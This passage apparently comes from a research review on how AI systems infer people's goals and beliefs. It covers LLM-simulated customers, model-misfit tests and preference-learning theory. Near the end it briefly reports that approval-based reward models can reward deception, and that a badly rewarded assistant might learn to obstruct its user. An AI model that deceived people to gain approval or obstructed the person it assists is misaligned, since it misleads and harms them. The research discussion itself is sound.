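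Zhou and colleagues score each difference as 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the simulator's value and H the human one. For short turns, GPT-4o gets 100 × 2/30, or about 7 out of 100. The overall score is the mean of six scores. Four are averages within kinds of behaviour, one is for how well the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's, and one is for how well the assistant's success rates with the simulator match those with people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

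When GPT-4o played the customer, the assistant's success rates differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, only slightly more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. But GPT-4o scored 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 between groups of people. A simulator can therefore predict fairly well how often an assistant succeeds while talking very little like a person. The overall score obscures this difference, which matters for theory of mind because an observer would learn from how the simulator talks.

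All the behavioural scores compare averages over many conversations, so a simulator could score well even if its customers all behaved identically, at the human average. The study therefore shows more about how far the typical simulated customer is from the typical person than about how much simulated customers differ from one another.

#### Effects on measured performance

The assistant in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to simulate users or human-like behaviour than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. Those four models also resembled people less than the best general-purpose models did. This doesn't contradict Münker and colleagues, who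 fine-tuned on the same kind of messages they used for testing. Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on customer conversations from their own study, because they needed those conversations for testing.

Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated customers were too low for some tasks and too high for others. They had selected tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many times out of five GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated customer. With American participants, the assistant succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% of those that had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of the first gap is a selection effect, since a task that fails five times may succeed on the sixth. The errors largely cancelled out, as the simulated success rates average 50% across the six levels and the rate with American participants was 45.2%.

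Among American participants, the simulated customers were a better substitute for speakers of Standard American English than for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success at each level of difficulty was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The assistant also succeeded less often with the second group, in 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6% for the first.

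The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the task or did only part of it. An observer has to interpret this sort of behaviour, and the simulated customers showed less of it.

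Changing the prompt gave mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the gaps by telling simulated customers to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more like people's, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in success rates grew.

Neither study trained an assistant on simulated customers and then tried it on people, so they don't test the prediction that such an assistant would do worse. They also don't show whether simulated customers rank competing assistants in the wrong order, because each study tested only one assistant with people. A simulator that makes every assistant look ten points better would still rank them correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many assistants in simulation, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

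### Training an observer on language-model agents

None of these studies compared how well theory-of-mind networks trained on language-model agents and on hand-built agents infer real people's goals and beliefs. Training on language-model agents would plausibly work better, since Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from people, predicted their choices better than most hand-written models did. However, those results measure Centaur's own predictions, not what another network would learn from Centaur's behavior.

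The customer studies suggest a reason for caution. If simulated customers state their whole request at the start, an observer trained to infer what a customer wants from the first few messages can succeed by reading off the request. It gets little practice with people who reveal what they want gradually, and its in-population baseline will be high because the training task was easy.

Many real conversations would also be rare in such a population. If 29% of turns are short and turns are independent, about 59% of ten-turn conversations contain at least three short turns. At GPT-4o's rate of 1%, only about one conversation in 8,800 does. Independence is a crude assumption, but this observer would clearly have seen few curt customers. A programmer can make a hand-built customer curt with one line of code, but has to think of doing so.

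The conversations that Zhou and colleagues recorded could be used for a direct test, because the instructions gave each person a goal. Researchers could train two identical observers on equal numbers of conversations, one set generated by prompted language models and the other by hand-written customer scripts. They could then test how well each observer predicts a real person's goal after that person's first, second and third messages. Each observer would also need a baseline, measured on new conversations from the population it was trained on. Testing whether the observers can infer beliefs would require something more, such as telling some participants something false about their order.

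A language model can also act as the observer, for instance when asked where Sally will look for her toy. Hu and colleagues described the evidence from such tests as mixed, and a good result would not show that the model behaves like a person when it plays one. Simulating people well does not show that a model judges their views accurately, either. GPT-5.1 was among the better simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study, but when it rated the same conversations as the human customers, it scored the assistant's human-likeness higher than they did by 55% of the rating scale. Many of the customers found talking to the assistant robotic, but GPT-5.1 described it as natural.

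## Detecting a person the network was not trained for

Any simulated population, whether hand-built or played by language models, will leave out some of the people an observer later watches. Anyone who relies on the observer needs to know when this has happened, and they cannot tell from its confidence.

In the example with the default option, the person prefers B but picked the default, A, in 12 of 20 choices, and the observer was over 99.98% sure that the person prefers A. As *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* points out, a belief that settles on one type of agent doesn't show that the agent is of that type. The observer also can't rule out either type completely, because agents of both types occasionally make each choice.

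### Testing the fit

A test of fit measures how often an agent of the favoured type would produce a record at least this unusual. An agent that prefers A picks it 90% of the time, so the chance that it picks A 12 times or fewer out of 20 is

P(X ≤ 12) = Σₖ₌₀¹² C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0004

or about 4 in 10,000. The chance that an agent that prefers B would pick A 12 times or more is about 6 in 100 million. Neither type fits, although the odds between them look decisive.

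An alarm also needs a cut-off. Suppose the observer rejects a type when that type would produce a record this extreme less than 1% of the time, and raises the alarm when it has rejected both types. With 20 choices, the alarm goes off when A is chosen between 7 and 13 times. A simulated agent sets it off 0.24% of the time, and this person sets it off 74% of the time. With 10 choices, only an exact five-five split raises the alarm, and the test detects the person one time in five. With 40 choices, it detects the person about 98% of the time. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) measures how long a robot's predictor takes to detect that its model can't explain a person's movements.

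Counting choices works here because the simulated agents' probabilities never change. In a maze, they change with every step. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, give a test for that case:

1. At each time step, the program stores the probabilities that its hypothesis gives to the agent's possible actions, and then the action the agent takes.
2. It also draws actions at random from those probabilities. This builds up artificial records of what the agent might have done if the hypothesis were right. Fifty such records were enough in their experiments.
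3. It scores every record. One of the scores divides the probability of the chosen action by that of the likeliest action, then averages over time.
4. It rejects the hypothesis if the real record's score differs from the artificial ones by more than chance would explain, with a threshold of p < 0.01.

In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half of them with a correct hypothesis, the test was right at close to 100% of time steps with most combinations of scores. A score based only on how often each action occurred did very badly when the hypothesis was wrong, because all these agents used every action about equally often over a long record.

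The false-alarm rate at any one step is probably lower than the threshold suggests. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy approximate the p-value by the ratio of a fitted curve's height at the observed score to its peak height. On a normal curve, this ratio falls below 0.01 only when the score is more than about three standard deviations from the mean, which happens by chance 0.24% of the time. But the test runs again at every step, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a long interaction.

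An alarm also doesn't mean the observer's conclusion is wrong. The person described earlier, who prefers B and picks it 75% of the time, would fail the test over 100 choices, yet the observer would be right that this person prefers B.

### What watching can't reveal

A person who prefers B but takes the default, A, 90% of the time has exactly the same choice probabilities as a simulated agent that prefers A. The test of fit will therefore pass both equally often, however long the record. After a typical 20 choices, 18 of A and 2 of B, the observer's odds for the wrong answer, that the person prefers A, are 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, to 1.

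Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found a similar limit with agents that adapt to the other player in a game. Some of these agents followed decision trees, which branch according to what the other player has done. If the other player never makes a certain move, the agent never uses the branch for that move, and a hypothesis that is wrong only about that branch passes every test. When the other player chose moves at random, the agents used more branches and the test detected many more wrong hypotheses. It still missed many when the agents were neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical probabilities.

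Changing the default is a more deliberate test. If B becomes the default, an agent that prefers A still picks A 90% of the time, so the chance that it picks B five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. A person who prefers B and tends to take defaults will almost always pick B. A switch to B shows that the default matters, but not what the person wants, because someone who mildly prefers A and takes most defaults would also switch. To tell these two people apart, the system has to offer a choice without a default, or ask.

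### Checking the input

A researcher can also check whether a person's record looks like the training data before trusting any inference from it. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes two ways to do this. The quick way is to plot summary statistics of the simulated data and see whether the real data fall within their range, though this can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The more thorough way is to train a second network to estimate how probable any record is under the simulator. If the real record is far less probable than all the simulated ones, the simulator is probably wrong.

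ToMnet already outputs a probability for each action, so it needs no second network to detect a person it was not trained for. A researcher could run it on 1,000 new simulated agents, record its average error on each, and flag any person for whom its average error falls outside the range that covers 99% of the agents. The false-alarm rate on simulated agents would then be 1% by design.

The accepted range of surprise, measured as −log p, needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Suppose a person picks A 100 times out of 100. This is the most probable record for an agent that prefers A, so a check for improbable records would accept it, yet such an agent would produce it only about 3 times in 100,000. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz et al., 2025) describes the typical set, which contains records whose surprise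 is close to the average. The average here is 0.33 nats per choice, compared with 0.11 for the person who always picks A and 0.98 for the person who picks A 60% of the time.

Schmitt and colleagues check the network's own summary of the data, which in ToMnet would be the character embedding.

1. During training on simulations, an extra term in the training error pushes the summaries towards a standard normal distribution.
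2. After training, the researchers pass new simulated datasets through the network and collect their summaries.
3. They measure how far the summaries of the real data lie from these, using the maximum mean discrepancy, MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)]. Here x and x′ are simulated summaries, y and y′ are real ones, and κ measures how similar two summaries are. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.
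4. They repeat the measurement many times with simulated data in place of the real data. The distance that only 5% of these repeats exceed becomes the cut-off, so the false-alarm rate is 5%.

On the reaction-time task, in which 10% of responses were lapses, the distance between summaries rose and fell with the network's error, measured as the distance between its posterior and the one from MCMC.

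| Lapses in the simulated reaction times | Error of the network | Distance between summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Very slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast guesses and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

These distances come from 100 datasets at a time, but an observer usually sees one person at a time. Schmitt and colleagues measured the effect of sample size with a model of the COVID-19 epidemic. Given a single time series from a simulator with one component missing, the test detected the fault 63% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the component. Given five series, it almost always did. When they applied the test to Germany's real case numbers from spring 2020, it detected no mismatch, and they concluded that their model was adequate. But they had only one real series, and with one series the test misses one of the faulty simulators 37% of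 the time. Similarly, a researcher could more easily detect a quirk that five people share than the same quirk in one person.

The check also can't detect anything the summary leaves out. In the experiment with normal distributions, a two-number summary revealed a wrong prior but not a change in noise or spread, while a four-number summary revealed all of them. If hesitation never helped ToMnet predict a simulated agent, training would not have pushed the character net to encode it, and a hesitant person's embedding could land in the middle of the simulated ones. ToMnet also adds up the vectors for past episodes, so a fair comparison would need simulated agents with the same number of episodes as the person.

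Another option is to train several observers from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. They should agree wherever the training data determine the answer, and may disagree on a record unlike any they trained on. An ensemble could therefore expose the silent errors that Schmitt and colleagues describe, but not a gap in the training population, because every observer that had learned Bayes' rule correctly would give the same wrong answer. Training each observer on a different population should help more, since one trained on agents that take defaults might give a different answer. This argument is based on how such networks learn, and measuring the false-alarm rate would require an experiment.

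### Correcting the network

Much of the research on misspecified simulators aims to repair faulty inferences as well as flag them. Elsemüller and colleagues note that the methods differ in which posterior they are meant to recover: the exact posterior of the assumed model, the posterior after discounting data that the model can't explain, or a posterior with a better prior.

Robust inference methods can still misjudge a person, depending on what they aim to estimate. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) trains a network on unlabeled real data, using relations that any correct application of Bayes' rule must satisfy, and reports much better robustness on data outside the simulations. In the default example, however, Bayes' rule itself leads to the wrong answer. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025)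 guarantees valid inference about the parameter that brings the model closest to the truth. In that example the parameter is "prefers A", so the guarantee could hold while the system still misjudged the person.

A simple remedy for lapses and other noise is to add similar noise to the training simulations. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, did this for the drift-diffusion model with outliers from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. Their network then tolerated a substantially larger share of outliers. According to Kühmichel and colleagues, this approach loses some accuracy.

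#### Aligning simulated and real data

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled real data during training. It adds a penalty, weighted by a factor λ, when the network's summaries of simulated and real data differ, so the network learns to rely on features that both share. Elsemüller and colleagues tested two versions. One penalises the MMD directly, and the other trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of summary while training the summary network to make them hard to tell apart. In one experiment, the networks had to recover clean images of handwritten digits from blurred ones. The table shows their average error.

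| Training method | Digits from another collection (wrong prior) | More blur | Random black and white pixels | Blacked-out rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations only | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Simulations with added noise | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
| Alignment by classifier, λ = 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| Alignment by MMD, λ = 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.266 | 0.264 |

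Alignment improved the results for every kind of unmodelled blur or noise, but worsened them when the prior was wrong, because the network discounted data that conflicted with the simulations, including data that could have corrected the prior. This suggests that, for people, alignment could help with random pauses but harm inference about someone of a kind that is rare in the training population.

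Alignment can also hide the mismatch that a check is meant to detect. With the wrong prior, classifier-based alignment cut the distance between simulated and real summaries from 0.249 to 0.016, while the error rose from 0.252 to 0.344. A check like that of Schmitt and colleagues would have shown much less sign of a problem after alignment. Elsemüller and colleagues therefore recommend a second check, in which researchers simulate data from the inferred parameters and compare them with the real data. In the default example, this check would reveal the same misfit as the test of fit.

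#### Using a few labelled cases

Other methods need a small set of real cases with known answers. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes RoPE, which starts with a network trained on simulations and uses the labelled cases to adjust how it summarises real data. RoPE then matches a batch of new real observations to simulated ones, spreading each match over several simulations to allow for uncertainty. Because it works on a batch, it suits a study with 50 participants better than an assistant with one new user. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes a method that keeps the original network unchanged and learns a correction to its posterior. This doesn't require knowing how the simulator is wrong.

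For a theory-of-mind network, the labelled cases would be people whose goals researchers had assigned or asked about. *MA-SBI* (2026) argues that such labels are usually missing where people need this kind of inference. Its method instead uses side information, such as text, and its main theorem limits the possible improvement by how much that information reveals about the simulator's error. A note that a customer never changes the default settings could therefore help, while a note of the customer's age probably would not. In the paper's tests, RoPE did better than *MA-SBI* when the error was structural and labelled cases could reveal it. *MA-SBI* also correctly left the posterior unchanged on a cognitive-science dataset that its simulator already fitted, but this does not show that it can detect unusual people.

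### A test with real people

Most of these detection results come from simulated agents, simulated lapses or images. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested detection on people in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot arm carried a cup and tried to learn from a person's guidance which of three things mattered to them: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop.

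The robot assumed that a person chooses a path x with probability proportional to exp(−β θ·Φ(x)), where Φ measures the three features and θ holds their weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the same β for an agent's efficiency, but Bobu and colleagues inferred it together with θ and interpreted it as confidence in the model. If β is low for every θ, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's behavior.

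Twelve people guided the arm by hand in each of four situations:

- When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right answer. The other two came too close to the laptop, so an alarm based on single demonstrations could have gone off wrongly for them.
- When they kept the cup away from their own body, which the robot didn't consider, confidence was low for every hypothesis.
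- When they did the same from another starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. For these, the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered.
- When they kept the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's model expected them to lower it at once. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, but all 12 together pointed to the right answer.

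The third situation is the default problem again, since an unmodelled motive produced behaviour that a modelled one explained well.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 participants correct the robot by pushing it while it moved. The robot estimated β by comparing the effort of a push with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the features it knew. A sideways push that only slightly lowers the cup is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. The robot learned less from these inefficient pushes. On tasks where people corrected something outside its model, its final path was closer to the desired one than when it learned equally from every push (p = 0.001). On the other tasks there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot significantly higher for understanding what they wanted.

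### After an alarm

The system can respond to an alarm by becoming less certain of its predictions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) lowers β when a person's movements surprise the robot, so the robot predicts a wider range of possible paths and moves more cautiously. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) similarly widens the range of actions that neural networks predict for human drivers. In the default example, the observer could lower β until its simulated agents picked their favourite only 60% of the time. The same 20 choices would then favour the wrong answer, "prefers A", by only 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a much less dangerous error.

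The system can also fall back on a simpler model. A count of past choices is enough to predict the next one, and it would correctly give A a probability of about 60% without inferring what the person wants. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using slower, non-amortised methods on the datasets their test flags, but if the simulator stays the same, this corrects only the network's own error. Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot that can't explain a correction should sometimes ignore it and carry on with its task.

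One suggestion is that a robot working with a person stop and ask them. Asking directly about A and B could settle the default example if the person answers candidly. But a system that asks only after an alarm would almost never ask the person who takes the default 90% of the time, because that person sets off the alarm no more often than a simulated agent does. To find such people, the system would sometimes have to change defaults or ask questions when nothing seems wrong, which would cause some interruptions.

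## What the gap means for systems that learn values from behaviour

A value learner infers what a person wants from their behaviour and acts on the result, for example by placing an order, moving a robot arm or editing a document. Misjudging someone can therefore do real damage, whereas the same mistake does little damage in an observer that only makes predictions.

### From a misreading to harm

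*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A system that assumes a different bias, such as overvaluing short-term rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

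The student would notice a deleted paper at once, but other mistakes can reinforce themselves. Suppose the observer from the default-option example runs a shopping assistant. After 12 choices of A and 8 of B, it wrongly concludes, at odds of 6561 to 1, that the person prefers A. It then fills in A on every order, and the person can change it. If the person goes on accepting A 60% of the time, the next 20 orders contain 12 acceptances and 8 changes to B, and the odds rise to 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. The assistant becomes more confident despite the eight corrections because its model assumes that someone who prefers A picks B one time in ten, so it attributes the corrections to chance.

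The person may also adapt to the assistant, as Ho and Griffiths would expect. Someone tired of changing the order may start accepting A nine times in ten. The assistant has then helped produce the evidence for its mistaken conclusion, and no test of fit would distinguish this person from one who prefers A.

### Why accurate predictions can hide wrong goals

Predicting the person's actions more accurately would not necessarily help a system learn their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even perfect prediction would not be enough to determine those goals.

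1. Describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. What the person does is p(R).
2. Let the system know this behaviour completely. It can already predict every action, so it learns nothing from further watching.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly this behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always does what the person does. The behaviour therefore rules out no goal.
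4. Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation out. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless, or wants precisely each action they take, or hates each action they take and always picks the worst one. Each requires only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of program.
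5. Reversing both parts of the true explanation adds almost nothing to its length. A person who wants R and plans with p behaves just like one who wants −R and plans with p reversed. Simplicity therefore can't separate a person's goals from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This is a conjecture supported by examples. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language and fail in contrived languages. The third step needs no measure of simplicity, so neither caveat affects it.

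A theory-of-mind network does output a goal, because every simulated agent in its training had both a goal and a way of planning, and the network learned which goals go with which behaviour. Applying the network to a person therefore assumes that people pursue what they want the way the simulated agents did. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative and argue that no amount of observation can supply them.

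### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions, and a machine could use them too.

Economists have long relied on added assumptions to infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If a person chooses among five actions in each of three situations, there are 15 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities supply only 12 independent numbers, since they must add up to one in each situation. One extra restriction per situation cuts the unknowns to 12, and a researcher who knows what the person expects and how they weigh the future can then calculate the rewards. If the rewards are already known, choices can be used to infer beliefs instead. For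 example, a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so their choices reveal what they expect to happen next, given reasonable limits on the form of their beliefs.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers both what the players of a competitive game want and how rationally they play. It assumes a formula for noisy choice and a known overall scale for the rewards, and it needs players who don't choose evenly at random. If the assumed scale is wrong, the method still finds the relative importance of the things the players want.

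Such assumptions are fairly safe in a game with fixed rules but less so for someone's shopping or working habits. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards are wrong. Even the right model may not be enough. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when the time comes some take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of agents who discount the future this way generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

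What people say is also evidence of their values, and often the easiest to collect. It is imperfect too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

### Whether to ask or act

A system could simply ask the person, and whether it does depends on its own probabilities. Let a wrong order cost the person 10 and a question cost 0.1. The observer with odds of 6561 to 1 gives the person 1 chance in 6562 of preferring B, so it expects acting to cost

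10 × 1/6562 ≈ 0.0015

which is about a sixty-sixth of the price of a question. It never asks. The person does prefer B, so the real loss is 10 on every order. Left alone, the person would have taken A 60% of the time and lost 6 on average, so the assistant has made things worse by 4 per order.

The decision rule is sound. Asking carries a loss of 0.1 and a mistake a loss of 10, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. At even odds, acting has an expected loss of 5, so an assistant that has seen no choices would ask. Once A leads by two choices, the assistant estimates a 1.2% chance of error and still asks. At a lead of three, the estimate falls to 0.14% and it stops asking. With this person, one option gets three ahead after about eight choices on average, and 77% of the time that option is A. Watching for a while before acting therefore removes the assistant's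 reason to ask, even though it seems prudent.

Even asking the person might not correct this observer's mistake. If the person answers "B" and the observer treats that answer as 99% reliable, its odds in favour of A fall from 6561:1 to about 66:1.

### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Since any fixed assumption about human biases may be wrong, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They generated mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty, and simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator. One planned perfectly, one short-sightedly, one with too much confidence, one with too little, and two with different forms of the time-inconsistency in the $100 example. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers trained a neural network that imitates a planning procedure to learn how the demonstrators planned, then worked backwards through it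 to infer the rewards.

They tried this in two ways. In the first, the network trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. In the second, which used no known rewards, it first learned to copy simulated perfect planners and then adjusted its model of the planner and its estimates of the rewards together. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards.

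| Demonstrator | Network that assumes perfect planning | Network that assumes noisy planning | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, no rewards known | Exact formula for near-perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
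| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions when all of them used the same kind of network. But the network was a poor substitute for the exact planning formula, and using it lowered scores by about 10 points when the demonstrators were perfect. The exact formula did best even with demonstrators who were biased but not noisy. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because these demonstrators usually ended up at the best square, and knowing that square was enough. With noisy demonstrators, the exact formula often failed almost completely.

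A variant without known rewards that skipped the practice on perfect planners recovered only 2.6% of the reward, yet it predicted the actions of perfect demonstrators in new mazes better than the version with the practice (72.4% against 63.6%). It recovered the same 2.6% for all 12 kinds of demonstrator, so its inferred rewards probably depended very little on what the demonstrators did. The network seems to have learned to copy behaviour whatever the reward, as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does. Anyone choosing between the two versions by how accurately they predicted actions would have picked the one that failed to infer goals.

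The demonstrators were all simulated. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may have habits specific to particular tasks.

Biases can also help an observer that knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The optimist's path reveals what they want, but only to an observer that knows they are optimistic.

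### How much a small error matters

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads a system to infer slightly wrong goals or very wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that both can happen.

Hong and colleagues have a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push a lever. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but whose inferred goal is far from the true one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the record. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

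Their good news needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes a person less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never reverses this. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π*‖π̃)]

Here θ* is the person's true goal, written as a list of numbers, and θ̃ is the inferred one. The divergence on the right compares the person's real choices, π*, with those the model predicts, π̃, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply behaviour singles out one goal. Improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred goal proportionally.

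When people with different goals behave almost alike, as with the person who nearly always takes the default, c is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error. Hong and colleagues also set aside the goal-and-planner ambiguity by assuming that the true model would give a single answer. Their bounds for particular biases can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a person whose discount factor is 0.9 per step when the model assumes 0.99, the bound on the divergence is 900 nats. A predictor that gives all five actions equal probability is never off by more than 1.6 nats.

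The experiments are more reassuring than the constants. In small mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred goal grew smoothly with the error in the model for several simulated biases. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. People misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed skilled play could conclude that they were aiming at a nearer pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from skilled play towards the imitation of the ten players, the inferred position became more accurate. But this gradual change is an easier test than a real project, where a new model may fix one error and add another.

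### Assistants trained on simulated people

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing every step, from training on simulated people to inferring a goal to helping real people. Its assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its network predicts both the player's next action and the type of block that belongs in each position, so part of it does the job of a theory-of-mind network. The assistant then searches ahead for helpful moves while still uncertain about the plan.

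The researchers needed simulated players to train it. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several kinds of player with them.

| Simulated player | Error in predicting real players' actions | Share of the house built in 10 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward by standard reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 99 |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100 |
| Copies the recordings | 1.89 | 41 |
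| Copies the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75 |
| Real players | | 80 |

Players trained only for reward were much too fast and predicted people badly. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated players. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the last kind of simulated player.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, once for practice and four times under different conditions. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With its help, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones by itself.

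A small amount of human data, combined with planning, was enough to produce an assistant that helped real people. The task was favourable because each block a player places shows directly what belongs there, and no default option obscures the choice. The study measured how much the assistant helped, and an assistant can help without having the whole plan right. The choice of reward also matters. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded an assistant only for its own correct blocks and noted that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to keep the person from building.

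The second test, on language models, provides evidence missing from the studies of simulated customers. Suh, Raj and colleagues (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with a language model playing a user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

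Other language models scored the assistants on a benchmark of real requests. The assistant trained with the role-player had a win rate of 55.4% over the original, which rose to 61.3% when the role-player was given personas. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator reached 68.4%. A larger fine-tuned simulator helped further, but a larger role-player did not. The advantage of human data was greatest in creative writing, role play and editing, and absent in mathematics and coding. This is what we would expect if the simulated users had mainly taught the assistants to work out what people want, which matters less when a question has one right answer.

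### Who is exposed

ToMnet and its successors are research systems, and the papers that introduced them report experiments. This suggests that the people a network trained in mazes could misread today are mostly volunteers. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, a review by researchers in psychiatry and computing, names self-driving cars, surgical robots and mental health care as fields where machines will need a theory of mind.

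The argument partly applies to language-model assistants, which already have a very large number of users. It applies most directly to assistants trained with simulated users, as the comparison by Suh and colleagues shows. Many developers also use a learned reward model, a network trained on people's judgements of which answer is better. These judgements come from real people, but the developers still have to assume that approval reflects what people value. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, and that this rewards deception. Someone who approves a confident wrong answer may like confidence or may have missed the error, and developers can't tell which from the approval alone.

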